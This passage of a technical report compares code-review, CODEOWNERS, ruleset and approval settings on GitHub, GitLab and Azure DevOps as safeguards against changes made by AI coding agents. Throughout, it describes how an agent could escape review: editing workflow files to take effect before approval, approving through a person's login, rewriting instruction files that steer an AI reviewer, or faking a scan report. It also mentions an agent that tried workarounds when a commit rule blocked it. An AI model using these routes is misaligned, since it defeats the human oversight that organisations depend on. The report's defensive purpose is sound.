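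GitHub has also made its defaults safer. Since December 2025, pull_request_target has always taken its workflow file from the default branch, so once a team fixes a faulty workflow there, old copies on other branches no longer pose a risk. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) made its standard tool for downloading code refuse most attempts to fetch a fork's pull request in a privileged workflow. A team can switch this protection off, and a workflow can still fetch the code by other means.

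The download restriction also doesn't cover pull requests from a branch of the same repository, where Copilot works. If Ruth's company has a privileged workflow that downloads and runs the code in every pull request, the tool will now block downloads of a stranger's code but not of Copilot's. A company that adopts a coding agent should therefore review workflows that were safe only because everyone who could push to the repository was a trusted colleague.

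The cache change, announced in GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), prevents workflows from altering the default branch's cache if outsiders can trigger them. It would block one part of an attack like the one on TanStack. In a few projects, these workflows run somewhat slower because they can no longer save files there for later runs.

GitHub is also testing rules that let administrators list who may start workflows and which events may trigger them. The rules can name Copilot or a particular GitHub App, according to GitHub's *Workflow execution protections*, and a trial mode shows what they would block. A company could use them to ban pull_request_target from all its repositories. They are less useful against an agent that works under Ruth's login, because any rule that blocks the agent also blocks Ruth.

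### Whether people look before they click

No study seems to have measured how often people read a change before they allow its workflows to run. The approval button is in the pull request's merge box, so a person can click it without opening the changed files. GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* lists reviewing those files as a step before approval, but it describes nothing that enforces that order.

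The closest evidence concerns code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers of agents' pull requests across 11,429 reviews. As they gained experience, the share they approved rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on the code. Easier work probably doesn't explain this, because the pull requests didn't get smaller and the rise followed reviewers' experience rather than the date. Some reviewers may have learned to find problems faster or to give agents better instructions. But the results are also consistent with reviewers becoming less careful, and clicking a button to allow a workflow takes less effort than reviewing code.

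Research on coding agents' requests for permission to run commands gives another reason for doubt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and traced 105 of them partly to the way users approved actions. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request was unclear about what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script. "Approve and run workflows" has the same weakness, because the button looks the same whether Ruth's agent has corrected a comment or rewritten the build script.

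*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions against reading repeated approvals as a sign of growing trust, since they may come from habit or pressure to deliver. Fewer manual approvals don't always mean less oversight, either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users used automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

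At least one developer has automated the approval step for first-time contributors' pull requests. mheap's tool approves every waiting workflow unless the pull request edits the workflow folder. Few people seem to have used it, so it isn't evidence that the practice is widespread, but it is a reasonable response to the problem. The script always checks for workflow edits, which a person on the twentieth pull request of the day might forget to do. However, it misses harmful code in a test or build script, which a careful reader could catch.

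The hold also requires reviewers to read a change before its tests run, but many want to know whether the tests pass before they spend time reading. If Daniel approves the workflows just to find out whether the fix is worth reviewing, he skips the inspection that the hold was supposed to ensure.

Inspecting a small change properly takes little time. A team whose tests use secrets should keep the hold. If a team's test workflows have a read-only token and no secrets, and its valuable passwords are in protected environments, the hold protects much less, and faster results may justify turning it off. The team should still block or check edits to workflow files, since an agent could edit one to give itself more access.

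A team that keeps the hold also has to make sure a person lifts it. When GitHub introduced the hold, it allowed programs to approve a run through its API, using a token with permission to manage GitHub Actions. An agent using Ruth's token might therefore start the workflows on another agent's change before anyone has read it.

In July 2026, GitHub introduced a separate, stricter hold for workflows in public repositories that it identifies as potentially malicious. Someone with write access has to approve these workflows through a logged-in web session, according to GitHub (2026), so a script that has only a token can't approve them. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) notes that GitHub hasn't disclosed how it picks the suspicious runs, and advises reviewers to escalate unclear cases rather than approve them "simply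 to clear the queue".

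## CODEOWNERS and path rules as fences around sensitive files

GitHub's basic approval count is the same for a workflow file as for a help page. To protect certain files more strictly, maintainers can name owners for them in a CODEOWNERS file, require approvals from a particular team, or block pushes that change them.

### How GitHub reads a CODEOWNERS file

Each line of a CODEOWNERS file contains a file pattern, followed by the people or teams who own the matching files. GitHub looks for the file in the .github folder, then in the repository's root, then in the docs folder, and uses only the first one it finds. If a team keeps its file in the root, merging a pull request that adds another one in .github overrides the entire root file.

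GitHub reads CODEOWNERS from the base branch, which the pull request would merge into, so Ruth's agent can't avoid an owner's review by removing that owner in the same pull request.

A match only sends the owner a review request, unless an administrator has turned on "Require review from Code Owners" for the branch.

If several patterns match a file, only the last one applies, so the order of the lines matters. Suppose Ruth's company has this file:

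```
*                      @example/developers
/.github/workflows/    @example/platform
/.github/CODEOWNERS    @example/platform
/.github/
```

Somebody added the last line so that owners wouldn't be bothered about changes to the bug report templates in the .github folder. A pattern with no owner after it lets anyone with write access approve changes to the matching files. Because this pattern comes last, it also removes the platform team as owner of the workflow files and of CODEOWNERS itself. If an agent edits .github/workflows/release.yml, which publishes the company's software, any colleague with write access can now approve the change. Moving the last line to second place fixes the mistake.

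GitHub wouldn't flag this file, because every line is valid. It highlights lines with invalid syntax and skips them, which can also leave a path without an owner. Several other mistakes have the same effect:

- If two owners of the same pattern are on separate lines, only the second one counts.
- Paths are case sensitive, so /Billing/ doesn't match a folder named billing.
- The pattern docs/* covers files directly in the docs folder but not in its subfolders.
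- If the only owner listed for a path loses write access, the path has no owner.

A developer can see who owns a file by opening it on GitHub and hovering over the shield icon, which also shows the CODEOWNERS line that assigns the owner.

### The required reviewer rule

GitHub previewed the required reviewer rule in November 2025 and made it generally available in February 2026. An administrator adds the rule to a ruleset, chooses a team, lists file patterns, and sets how many of the team's members must approve changes to matching files. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* gives the example of requiring two approvals from the security team for changes to authentication files.

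| | CODEOWNERS | Required reviewer rule |
|---|---|---|
| Location | A file in each repository | A ruleset for a repository, an organization or an enterprise |
| Who can change it | Anyone with write access, subject to the branch's rules | Administrators and people whose role lets them edit rules |
| Who can be named | Individuals and teams | Up to 15 teams |
| Approvals it can require | One, from any listed owner | Up to 10 from each team |
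| How to make an exception | A later line with a different owner or none | A later pattern that starts with "!" |

The required reviewer rule is harder for an agent to weaken than CODEOWNERS. An agent with ordinary write access can propose a change to CODEOWNERS, and a busy reviewer may approve it, but the agent can't edit a ruleset. This protection depends on keeping administrator rights away from agents, which Bashi had not done.

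A company with two hundred repositories can also set the rule once, whereas CODEOWNERS would need a file in each. But the rule accepts only teams, so the company would have to create a team for Daniel to name him as the tax expert. Repositories that belong to a personal account can't use the rule because they have no teams.

The two tools also differ when a file matches more than one pattern. If the login folder has its own package.json, CODEOWNERS applies only the last matching line, so either the security team or the platform team owns the file. With the required reviewer rule, each team has its own patterns and its own number of approvals, so the file should need both teams. GitHub doesn't explain whether somebody who belongs to both can satisfy both requirements with one approval. (GitLab handles such cases with sections inside its own CODEOWNERS file.)

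GitHub recommends using the rule alongside CODEOWNERS, which can still name individuals and request optional reviews. In the *Preview Feedback* forum thread, one customer with a large repository already needed 26 patterns for a single team. Another complained that subteams were missing from the list of teams, though GitHub may have fixed this since.

### Blocking the push

Code owners and required reviewers can block only the merge. That is too late for workflow files, because an agent's edit to one can take effect as soon as the tests run. With a push rule, GitHub refuses any push that changes a listed path, so the edit never reaches the repository.

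ghsioux (2025), in *7 Cool Things You Can Do with GitHub Rulesets*, published a sample rule that blocks changes to .github/workflows/* for everyone except people with one particular role. The post suggests similar rules for deployment scripts and for Terraform files, which describe a company's cloud servers, networks and permissions. Its Terraform pattern, terraform/*.tf, may miss files in subfolders. To cover a whole folder, GitHub's own example uses the form test/demo/\*\*/\*.

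GitHub applies push rules to all branches and every fork of the repository, but offers them only for private and internal repositories. So an open-source project has to rely on its merge rules.

A push rule blocks Ruth as well as her agent, so someone with permission to bypass it has to make every legitimate change to those files. That person also has to keep their login from agents, which could use it to bypass the rule. Adding Copilot to the bypass list would let it change the files the rule is meant to protect.

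### A fence for a repository that agents use

Ruth's company might use these rules in a private repository:

| Files | Suitable rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow files | Push rule, with a bypass for the platform team | An edit can take effect before the merge |
| Dependency manifests, such as package.json and its lock file | Code owner, the platform team | Agents and Dependabot often have good reason to change them |
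| Infrastructure, such as Terraform files | Required reviewer rule, two approvals from the platform team | A short change can open a network or delete a database |
| Authentication code | Required reviewer rule, two approvals from the security team | A mistake can expose every customer's account |
| CODEOWNERS, in all three possible locations | Push rule, and the platform team as owner | An edit can remove the owners of other files |
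| Agent instruction files, such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md | Push rule, or two required approvals if agents help to maintain them | An edit can affect all later work by agents, and automated reviews too |

Instruction files need protection before the merge because Copilot's code reviewer reads them from the branch under review. In June, GitHub (2026) added the AGENTS.md file in the repository's root to the files the reviewer uses. In July, GitHub (2026) added REVIEW.md, GEMINI.md and CLAUDE.md. A code owner can refuse to merge an agent's edit to one of these files, but may already have read a Copilot assessment that the edit made more favorable. Qodo, which sells a competing reviewer, warns in *GitHub Copilot code review* that people should watch for pull requests that change the rules used to review them. A push rule that blocks edits to these files removes the need to spot such changes.

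Teams can also run setup steps for Copilot's reviewer from copilot-code-review.yml. That file is in the workflows folder, so the first rule in the table covers it.

Companies that let an AI approve changes should also exclude all these files from AI approval, using Copilot's file path limit or a rule in Claude Approvals. The built-in list of protected files in Claude Approvals omits AGENTS.md.

Suppose Ruth's agent fixes the tax rounding, upgrades a package and edits the test workflow. GitHub rejects the push because of the workflow edit. The agent removes that edit, pushes again and opens the pull request. Someone on the platform team has to approve it because the package upgrade changed package.json. If Daniel is on that team, his approval can satisfy both the code owner requirement and the company's usual one-approval rule.

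The agent might also try to get the same result by editing a script that the workflow runs, which the push rule doesn't cover. The company should add such scripts to the list if they run with access to secrets.

### Keeping bots off the list of owners

Bashi plans to name only people as code owners, so that a bot's approval is never enough to change those people's files. The bot's approval might still count toward the required number of approvals, but GitHub would block the merge until an owner also approved.

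GitHub confirmed in a reply to 0gajun that apps can't be code owners. Another participant in that thread had written an app that merged small changes. It worked in a test repository, but GitHub refused the merge in a repository with a CODEOWNERS file, even though the app had permission to merge.

Apps apparently can't join teams either, so approvals from apps or Copilot probably can't satisfy the required reviewer rule. A team can test this with a harmless pull request.

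Machine users, however, can be owners. In the forum thread *Allow code owners to review their own PRs*, one participant described using two machine users to get automated changes merged, because the first couldn't approve its own pull request. One of the two belonged to the team that owned the folder. The commit *chore(.github): add auto-approve bot to codeowners* adds a bot to another project's code owners list so that its approval counts as an owner's review. The commit shows the project's intent, but not whether GitHub accepted the approval.

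Anyone who wants only people as owners therefore has to check the accounts listed in CODEOWNERS and the members of any team named there, because somebody can add a machine user to a team without editing the file. Neither check would reveal an agent that approves through Daniel's own login.

Some teams want a bot to approve changes to certain owned files, such as the lock file in a routine update. Extra CODEOWNERS keeps people listed as owners in CODEOWNERS and uses a separate policy to define what bots may approve. An organization's administrators choose which apps may take part, and each repository lists the paths where an app may approve in place of a particular owner. By default, no app can approve changes to workflow files or CODEOWNERS itself in place of a person.

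To use the tool, a team has to turn off GitHub's code-owner requirement and require the tool's check instead. The tool's documentation advises against this in production for now. GitHub attaches a check's result to a commit, so if two pull requests share a head commit, one can briefly show the other's passing result.

### How often agents change these files, and who owns them

Ghaleb found that projects merged 67.8% of the agents' pull requests that changed test or deployment configuration, compared with 71.8% of the agents' other pull requests. Popular public repositories accepted 1,615 such changes, so a rule for workflow files would apply often enough to matter.

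Agents' work on infrastructure is growing quickly. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) examined 349,156 pull requests that changed infrastructure files between January 2025 and May 2026. Agents contributed to fewer than 100 a month before May 2025 and to 8,057 in May 2026, or about 23% of that month's total. The median agent pull request was 247 to 302 lines long, compared with 71 for the median human one.

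In about 72% of the agents' pull requests, the only sign of an agent was in the commits, for example in a co-author line. Nearly all of these came from developers' accounts. A rule that applies only to bot accounts would miss them, but path rules apply whichever account opens the pull request.

Barrak and colleagues used a language model to classify the changes and checked samples by hand. Of the agents' pull requests that added resources to existing infrastructure, 24.1% broadened permissions, which is a good reason to have an expert review such pull requests. Across all types of change, however, the researchers could not establish a difference between agents and people in how often they broadened permissions.

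Few popular projects used CODEOWNERS to protect sensitive files before coding agents became common. *Automated Code Review Assignments* (Lulla, Kula and Treude, 2025) examined the 10,000 most-starred GitHub repositories, using data up to October 2024. Only 675 had a CODEOWNERS file, and 30 of those files were invalid. The median valid file had two rules.

In 244 of the 645 valid CODEOWNERS files, the only rule was a catch-all, which gives every file the same owners. Such a rule covers workflow files but doesn't assign them to anyone with special knowledge of them. The pattern /.github/ appeared in 48 CODEOWNERS files, /.github/workflows/ in 14 and /package.json in 10.

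Lulla and colleagues couldn't see which repositories required an owner's approval. They found 120 repositories with at least ten pull requests that changed files with an individual owner. An owner had approved at least 90% of such pull requests in only 15 of these repositories, and the median approval rate was 41%. The rates would be much higher if most of the repositories had required an owner's approval, so many of them probably used CODEOWNERS only to request reviews.

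### Owners who can't or don't protect their files

One owner's approval is enough, so if a company lists Daniel, its tax expert, and a team of forty developers as owners of the billing folder, any of those developers can approve a change without him. To make sure an expert reads every change, the company has to list only experts as owners and wait when they are away.

Large teams also receive many requests that most of their members can ignore. Fullstory's *How we tamed GitHub CODEOWNERS with bots* describes GitHub's notifications as a "huge impediment" after the company's engineering team doubled in a year. The company wrote bots to manage them. A team of three or four experts is a reasonable compromise, since one is usually available and each can expect to read a fair share of the changes.

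Even a small team may struggle with the number of pull requests that agents produce. Lulla and colleagues found that owners did 26% more review work per pull request in the year after projects adopted CODEOWNERS than before. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) report that 77.8% of the practitioners they surveyed had also seen an increase in the number of pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. An owner with forty requests waiting may approve some without reading them, and those approvals still satisfy the rule.

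Some code owners are no longer active. Lulla and colleagues looked at ten owners who were not among their projects' main contributors, and three had made no commits, opened no pull requests and reviewed nothing between 2022 and 2024. If a path's only owner is inactive and owner approval is required, the team has to bypass the rule or change the list of owners.

A code owner may also be the person who asked for the change. If Ruth owns the billing folder and asks an agent from a company other than GitHub to change it, and the agent opens the pull request under a bot identity, her approval satisfies the code-owner rule. Her approval may satisfy that rule even on Copilot's pull requests, where GitHub doesn't count it toward the required number of approvals. Setting the required reviewer rule to two approvals from the team avoids the problem, since Ruth can give only one.

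Branch protection settings or the ruleset's bypass list may let administrators bypass all of this. A company preparing for an audit may rely on an automated check, such as the one in Kertos' *Ensure code owner approval is required for owned code changes*, which verifies that a CODEOWNERS file exists and that the branch requires owners' approval. The faulty file at the start of this section would pass both tests, although it leaves the workflow files without an owner, so an auditor should also look up who owns a few important files.

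A file's location is only a rough guide to its risk, and this is the hardest gap to close. Ruth's program might round tax in the billing folder using a function from a shared folder, and an agent could change that function without any billing owner seeing it. An agent might also move login code into a new folder while tidying up. The security team would presumably have to approve the move, because it changes files they own, but later edits in the new folder won't need their approval unless somebody updates the patterns. A catch-all pattern on the first line of CODEOWNERS at least gives every new folder an owner.

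Path rules also slow down harmless changes. In Barrak and colleagues' study, about three quarters of the agents' additions to existing infrastructure didn't broaden anyone's permissions, but a rule for the whole folder would require the same approvals for every addition. For some risks, a required test is more precise. It can catch Ruth's rounding mistake in whichever file the agent makes it, as long as the agent can't change the test without an owner's approval.

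## GitLab: approval rules and agents that act for a person

When GitHub's Copilot opens a pull request, the author is a bot, so GitHub needs a special rule to keep the requester's approval from counting. When someone asks one of GitLab's own agents for a change, GitLab records that person as the author, so the rule against approving your own code already applies. The protection therefore depends on GitLab's ordinary approval settings, some of which are permissive by default.

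### Approval rules and their defaults

An approval rule sets how many people must approve a pull request and who they may be, according to GitLab's *Merge request approval rules*. A project can have several rules, and one person's approval counts toward every rule that includes them. Rules that can block a merge require the paid Premium or Ultimate plan. On the Free plan, approvals are optional, according to GitLab's *Merge request approvals*.

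The paid plans also include settings that determine how the rules work. The defaults below come from GitLab's *Merge request approval settings*.

| Setting | Default | Strict choice |
|---|---|---|
| Can the author approve? | No | No |
| Can people who added commits approve? | Yes | No |
| Do new changes remove earlier approvals? | Yes | Yes |
| Can people change the approval rules on a single pull request? | Yes | No |
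| Do approvers have to log in again to approve? | No | Yes |

GitLab removes stale approvals by default, whereas on GitHub an administrator has to turn this on. GitLab checks whether a pull request has changed by comparing a fingerprint of its diff, so an approval can stay in place after an update from main that doesn't alter the proposed change. Bashi's engineers might have had to repeat fewer approvals with this check.

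The most dangerous default lets an author with at least the Developer role, which most programmers on a project have, add or remove approval rules on their own pull request. GitLab acknowledges that authors can use this to override the ban on self-approval. A team that relies on the ban should also turn on "Prevent editing approval rules in merge requests".

An administrator can lock these settings for a whole GitLab installation, and a company can lock them for the top-level group that contains its projects. Maintainers, who manage a project's settings, then can't loosen them. But a group's lock on rule changes covers only individual pull requests, so Maintainers can still edit the project's own list of rules. Of these two locks, only the installation-wide one prevents that, and GitLab.com customers can't set it because they don't administer the installation.

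The requirement to log in again could prevent approvals like those at Bashi, where agents used Manji's account. An agent that has only Daniel's access token presumably couldn't enter his password or go through his company's login page.

### Two identities in one token

GitLab calls its AI features Duo. According to GitLab, a developer can start the coding agent, GitLab Duo Developer, by assigning it an issue, selecting "Generate MR" or mentioning it in a discussion.

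A Duo agent works through a service account, using a token that also contains the ID of the person who started the task. GitLab's *Composite identity* explains that a request succeeds only if both the service account and the person have permission. The service account has the Developer role, so an agent started by a Maintainer doesn't get the Maintainer's extra rights. It therefore shouldn't be able to switch off a project's approval rules, whereas sessions using Manji's administrator login at Bashi could.

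An early GitLab design, *Composite Identity for Service Accounts*, called for the service account to be the author of the agent's activity. GitLab's current guide for its own programmers, *Composite Identity*, makes an exception for pull requests. The person who started the task must always be the pull request's author, because they could otherwise approve it.

GitLab justifies this by arguing that, for compliance purposes, prompting an AI to write code counts as writing it. It cites SOC 2 and other frameworks that typically require different people to write and approve a change. GitLab's approach, like GitHub's requester rule, fits the lenient reading of SLSA's two-party rule.

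Composite identity also covers other companies' agents when developers run them through GitLab's agent platform. GitHub's documentation mentions its requester rule only for Copilot.

For each commit, Git records an author, who wrote the change, and a committer, who added it to the history. When a Duo agent pushes commits for Ruth, GitLab lists the service account as the author and Ruth as the committer. Daniel can therefore see that an agent wrote the code, even though the pull request is in Ruth's name.

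The committer also matters when a second person instructs the agent. Suppose Daniel, while reviewing Ruth's pull request, asks Duo to change how the program handles refunds. Daniel becomes the committer of that code. By default, he can still approve the pull request, including the part he requested, unless the team has turned on "Prevent approvals by users who add commits". GitHub's documentation is unclear about the same case for Copilot.

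This setting has two weaknesses:

- If Ruth rebases the pull request, which rewrites its commits on top of the latest main, she becomes the committer of Daniel's part as well. GitLab warns that someone in Daniel's position may then be able to approve.
- When GitLab signs commits made through its website or API, it may replace the committer with its own identity. It then uses the Git author to decide who can't approve. If that author is the agent's service account, the setting could miss Daniel.

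### Agents that run without a person

On 19 November 2026, GitLab released scheduled automations as a beta feature, according to the copy of its announcement in Releasebot's *Gitlab Release Notes* (2026). An automation can run an agent as often as every 15 minutes. It uses a dedicated service account, and the token contains no person's ID.

The service account is then both the pull request's author and its committer. Under GitLab's documented settings, Ruth could write the instructions for a nightly job that edits payment code and then approve the pull requests it opens. Turning on the committer setting wouldn't prevent this, because she isn't a committer. On GitHub, the creator of a Copilot automation can't approve its pull requests.

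The same gap can arise when a company connects an agent itself. Administrators can't turn on composite identity on the page where they create service accounts, so a programmer has to enable it separately. If the company uses an ordinary service account, the bot is the author, so Ruth can approve the change she requested.

### What an auditor can trace

Since version 19.3, GitLab's audit log has listed the service account as acting "on behalf of" the person when an agent uses composite identity. An auditor can also see who started each agent session.

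The records have gaps, though. GitLab deletes sessions after a set period, and its log of individual API requests doesn't include Git operations such as copying a repository. According to a late 2025 entry in GitLab's issue tracker, the activity feed named the person instead of the service account when an agent updated a pull request.

Putting two identities on a commit also caused problems under a rule that rejects commits from unverified users. GitLab's *Add composite identity checks for commit* describes an agent that struggled to push under this rule and tried workarounds. The fix makes GitLab check the commit against the person the agent is working for. Companies without the fix may be tempted to drop the rule for everyone.

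### Whether software can give a counted approval

GitLab Duo can review pull requests, and since November 2026 a beta setting has let it approve them or request changes. GitLab's *Code Review Flow* states that Duo's approval does not count toward required approvals. Duo's request for changes can block a merge if the project lets people's requests for changes block one. The block remains until Duo approves in a later review or a user bypasses it.

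Copilot's reviewer works in almost the opposite way. Its approval can count, but it apparently can't block a merge. GitLab's choice suits a team that wants a second person to review every change, because a mistaken approval by Duo doesn't replace Daniel's.

Ruth may be able to get Duo to withdraw an objection by replying to it. GitLab advises developers to explain in a reply why the code is correct, and says that Duo "accepts the explanation and does not raise the point again". If Ruth wrongly claims that the company must round tax on each line, Duo may drop a correct objection and lift its block. Daniel must still approve the change, but he may assume that Ruth fixed the problem.

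Duo's approvals might count in future. GitLab's *Support request for changes and approvals with Duo Code Review* proposed letting each organization decide whether they count, are compulsory or are only advice. Many projects block merging until people have resolved every comment thread, including Duo's. GitLab's *MR Code review*, a customer request from February 2026, asks for an option to exclude Duo's threads.

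Other service accounts apparently can give approvals that count. GitLab's rules for eligible approvers refer to project membership and roles, and don't exclude service accounts. GitLab also advises customers who automate both creating and approving pull requests on how to time the two steps. A team can test whether these approvals count by having a service account approve a harmless change.

A team that wants only people to approve should list only people in its rules, but that isn't always enough. If a rule requires more approvals than it lists approvers, GitLab accepts the rest from anyone else with at least the Developer role. For example, if a rule lists only Daniel but requires two approvals, a bot with that role could give the second.

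### Policies that a security team controls

On the Ultimate plan, a security team can set approval policies for many projects at once. The team keeps these policies in a separate project, so a developer who can edit an application's code doesn't necessarily control its policies. According to GitLab's *Merge request approval policies*, the policies apply only to pull requests into protected branches.

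A policy can require approval for every such pull request, or only when a security scan finds a problem. It can name individuals, groups or roles as approvers. It can also override a project's settings, for example by preventing authors and committers from approving.

Those two overrides work only on pull requests that violate the policy. A policy that covers all commits should catch every change, but if it covers only unsigned commits, signed changes would remain under the project's own settings. The overrides also have no effect in warn mode, which lets a team try a policy without blocking merges.

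Policies that depend on scans have another weakness, because GitLab doesn't check whether a scan report is authentic. An agent that can edit the project's pipeline might replace the scan with a job that produces a report without any findings. Deleting the scan doesn't avoid the policy, since GitLab normally requires approval when a report is missing. GitLab offers other policies that force particular scans or jobs to run, and a company that relies on scan results should use them too.

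A policy can exempt particular people, roles, tokens and service accounts, and GitLab logs each use of an exemption. Exemptions are intended for trusted automation, such as routine dependency updates. Exempting a coding agent's account is much riskier, because whoever writes the agent's instructions might be able to put code into main without anyone's approval.

Two entries in GitLab's issue tracker report exemptions that don't work properly. In *Security policy bypass_settings ignored for service accounts when evaluating approval rules*, a customer had exempted the account of Renovate, the dependency bot. The account could push directly to a protected branch, but its pull requests still needed approval. *MRAP `approval_settings` affect merge requests despite `bypass_settings`* reports that a policy's overrides also apply to pull requests that should be exempt. Both faults lead to too much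 review, which is safer than too little, but a frustrated team might let the bot push straight to main without any review.

On 25 November 2026, GitLab announced fixes for two faults that let developers get around approval rules under certain conditions, according to Releasebot's copy of the announcement. One let a developer change approved code and merge it with the earlier approvals still in place, because the fingerprint GitLab used to detect changes was too weak. The other let authors approve their own pull requests even when a policy prohibited it. GitLab.com already had the fixes, but companies that run GitLab themselves have to install them.

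### Code owner sections

On GitLab's paid plans, a CODEOWNERS file can have sections, each with its own number of required approvals. Ruth's company might use this file:

```
[Payments][2] @example/payments
/payments/

[Security] @example/security
/payments/keys/
```

If an agent changes a file in /payments/keys/, the pull request needs two approvals from the payments group and one from the security group. GitHub would apply only the last matching line of a CODEOWNERS file. GitLab does the same within a section but applies each section separately, according to its *Advanced CODEOWNERS configuration*. Someone who belongs to both groups can count toward both requirements, so two people may be enough to meet both.

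Once the team turns on code owner approval for the protected branch, a code owner who has added commits to a pull request can't approve it if it affects files they own. The rule should also exclude an owner who asked Duo for part of the change, since GitLab records that person as the committer.

A spelling mistake can remove this protection, because GitLab automatically approves the requirement for any line without a valid owner. The same can happen when a line's only owner has left the company. A heading that starts with ^ makes the whole section optional, so a reviewer should look for that character when an agent edits the file.

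### Pipelines on an agent's change

GitLab runs automated jobs in pipelines, which are defined in a file named .gitlab-ci.yml. A pipeline normally starts as soon as the agent pushes its branch, without waiting for a person. Like GitHub, GitLab usually uses the branch's version of that file, so an agent's edit to the file takes effect before Daniel has seen the change.

Teams store passwords and other secrets for these jobs as variables. If an administrator marks a variable as protected, ordinarily only pipelines for protected branches and tags receive it. An agent usually works on a new, unprotected branch, so the tests on Ruth's payment change shouldn't get the protected password for the live payment system. The tests still get unprotected variables, so a company should check that none of them contains a valuable secret. If the company uses a broad pattern to protect every branch, the agent's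 branch may count as protected too.

A team can make a job wait for a person by marking it as manual. This is less secure than GitHub's workflow hold because the agent can remove the mark in its own branch. A protected variable is safer because GitLab withholds it from unprotected branches, and editing the pipeline file doesn't make a branch protected.

Duo's agents also run as pipeline jobs. When the sandbox that isolates an agent was unavailable, GitLab used to show a warning and run the agent anyway. Since version 19.6, a company on a paid plan can make the job fail instead.

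Version 19.6 also added a beta setting for agents that connect to GitLab through its MCP server, an interface that gives AI programs access to GitLab's tools. A group's owners can allow or block each tool, or require the user's permission each time an agent uses it. If Ruth is using the agent, she gives that permission herself, so the setting doesn't require a second person's approval.

### Who can approve a change to payment code

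Suppose Ruth asks Duo to change the payment code in a project that requires one approval. In the strict column, the company has chosen and locked all the strict settings and requires one approval from a payments owner. Daniel is a payments owner, and all the listed owners are people.

| Who wants to approve | Default settings | Strict settings |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | No, unless she changes the rules on her pull request | No |
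| Daniel, who has only reviewed the change | Yes | Yes |
| Daniel, after asking Duo to add to the change | Yes | No |
| GitLab Duo's reviewer | Its approval doesn't count | Its approval doesn't count |
| Another service account with the Developer role | Apparently yes | Not enough without a payments owner |

Under the default settings, Ruth's change can merge without a second person's approval if she edits the approval rules or if a service account approves it. The strict settings prevent both, but they can leave a small team with nobody to approve a pull request. This happens if Daniel is the only payments owner besides Ruth and he asks Duo for a correction. He would have to ask Ruth to request the correction instead.

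The strict settings still don't cover the same change when a scheduled automation makes it. If Ruth is a payments owner and wrote the automation's instructions, she can apparently give the one required approval. The company can require two approvals for payment code, or keep the people who write these automations off the list of payments owners.

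## Azure DevOps and Bitbucket, with a comparison of the four platforms

GitHub has its requester rule for Copilot, and GitLab makes the person who starts one of its agents the author of the pull request. Microsoft and Atlassian document no equivalent for Azure DevOps or Bitbucket. On both platforms, an author's own approval normally doesn't count. But if an agent opens the pull request from its own account, the person who asked for the change isn't the author and can apparently approve it.

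### Votes in Azure DevOps

Azure DevOps is Microsoft's set of tools for planning, storing and building software. Its code hosting service is Azure Repos, and its merge conditions are called branch policies. According to Microsoft, once a branch has a required policy, nobody can delete the branch and every change must go through a pull request.

Reviewers vote to approve a pull request, reject it or make it wait. The main policy sets a minimum number of approvals. If the minimum is one, Daniel's approval is enough for Ruth's tax fix, as long as no other reviewer has voted to wait or reject. Administrators can allow merges despite such votes.

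In Microsoft's option "Allow requestors to approve their own changes", "requestor" means the account that created the pull request, not the person who asked an agent for the change. Ruth can vote for her own pull request either way, but her vote counts only when the option is on. She can then meet a minimum of one reviewer by herself.

By default, anyone who can push to a branch in Azure DevOps can also approve its pull request. Administrators can turn on "Prohibit the most recent pusher from approving their own changes", which is similar to GitHub's last-push approval. They can also choose what happens to votes when somebody pushes a new revision, called an iteration.

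| Option for new pushes | Daniel's earlier approval | Daniel's earlier rejection |
|---|---|---|
| None selected | Still counts | Stays |
| At least one approval on the last iteration | Stays, but somebody has to approve the new revision | Stays |
| At least one approval on every iteration | As above, and an approver's vote doesn't cover unapproved revisions that they pushed | Stays |
| Reset all approval votes | Removed | Stays |
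| Reset all reviewer votes | Removed | Removed |

Resetting all votes after a new push is risky when agents write the code, because it clears rejections as well as approvals. Suppose Daniel rejects an agent's change and the agent, which has its own account, pushes another commit. Ruth's approval could then be enough to merge the code Daniel rejected before he looks at it again. Resetting only the approvals keeps his rejection in place.

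The option to require approval on every iteration covers a case that a ban on the most recent pusher misses. Suppose Daniel pushes a correction and the agent then pushes a formatting fix. The agent is now the most recent pusher, so the ban doesn't stop Daniel from approving a revision that contains his own unreviewed code. Under the stricter option, somebody else has to approve because Daniel's approval doesn't cover the iteration he pushed. But if Daniel asked the agent for the correction instead of writing it, the agent's account pushed both revisions and neither option excludes him.

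### Reviewers for particular files

Azure DevOps can add reviewers automatically when a pull request changes certain files. Administrators list people or groups, give the file paths, and decide whether the reviewers' approval is required. If it is, every listed person must approve, along with at least one member of each listed group. If the policy lists only one group, administrators can require approval from several of its members.

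This is stricter than GitHub's CODEOWNERS, where one owner's approval is enough. A company that lists Daniel by name for the billing folder requires his vote on every billing change, even if it also lists a group of forty developers. It also has to plan for Daniel's own billing changes. The path policy and the minimum number of reviewers policy have separate options for counting the creator's vote, so Daniel's vote on his own pull request could satisfy the first policy but not the second.

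Unlike CODEOWNERS, Azure DevOps treats paths as case-insensitive and applies /billing/* to subfolders. But it ignores any path that starts with neither a slash nor a wildcard, so billing/* has no effect.

Administrators keep these rules in the branch's settings, not in a file in the repository, so an agent can't weaken them through a pull request. To change them, the agent would need the "Edit policies" permission or membership in the Project Administrators group.

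An auditor can list a project's policies with one command, but has to check that each policy is both switched on and blocking, since otherwise it won't stop a merge. Microsoft's sample output contains two policies named "Required reviewers" that would both fail this check, because one is blocking but switched off and the other is on but optional. Microsoft's sample command for creating a policy requires two approvals, but it counts the creator's own vote, allows merging despite rejections and keeps old votes after a push. An administrator who copied it would have a two-approval rule that Ruth and one colleague could satisfy, even if the colleague had voted on an earlier revision.

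Microsoft (2026) reports that it keeps its code in hundreds of thousands of repositories on Azure Repos and GitHub, and that settings managed by hand often drift. It runs a service that compares each repository's policies with a target and corrects the differences. Such a service could still miss a brief change like the ten-second one at Bashi.

### Whom Azure DevOps treats as the requestor

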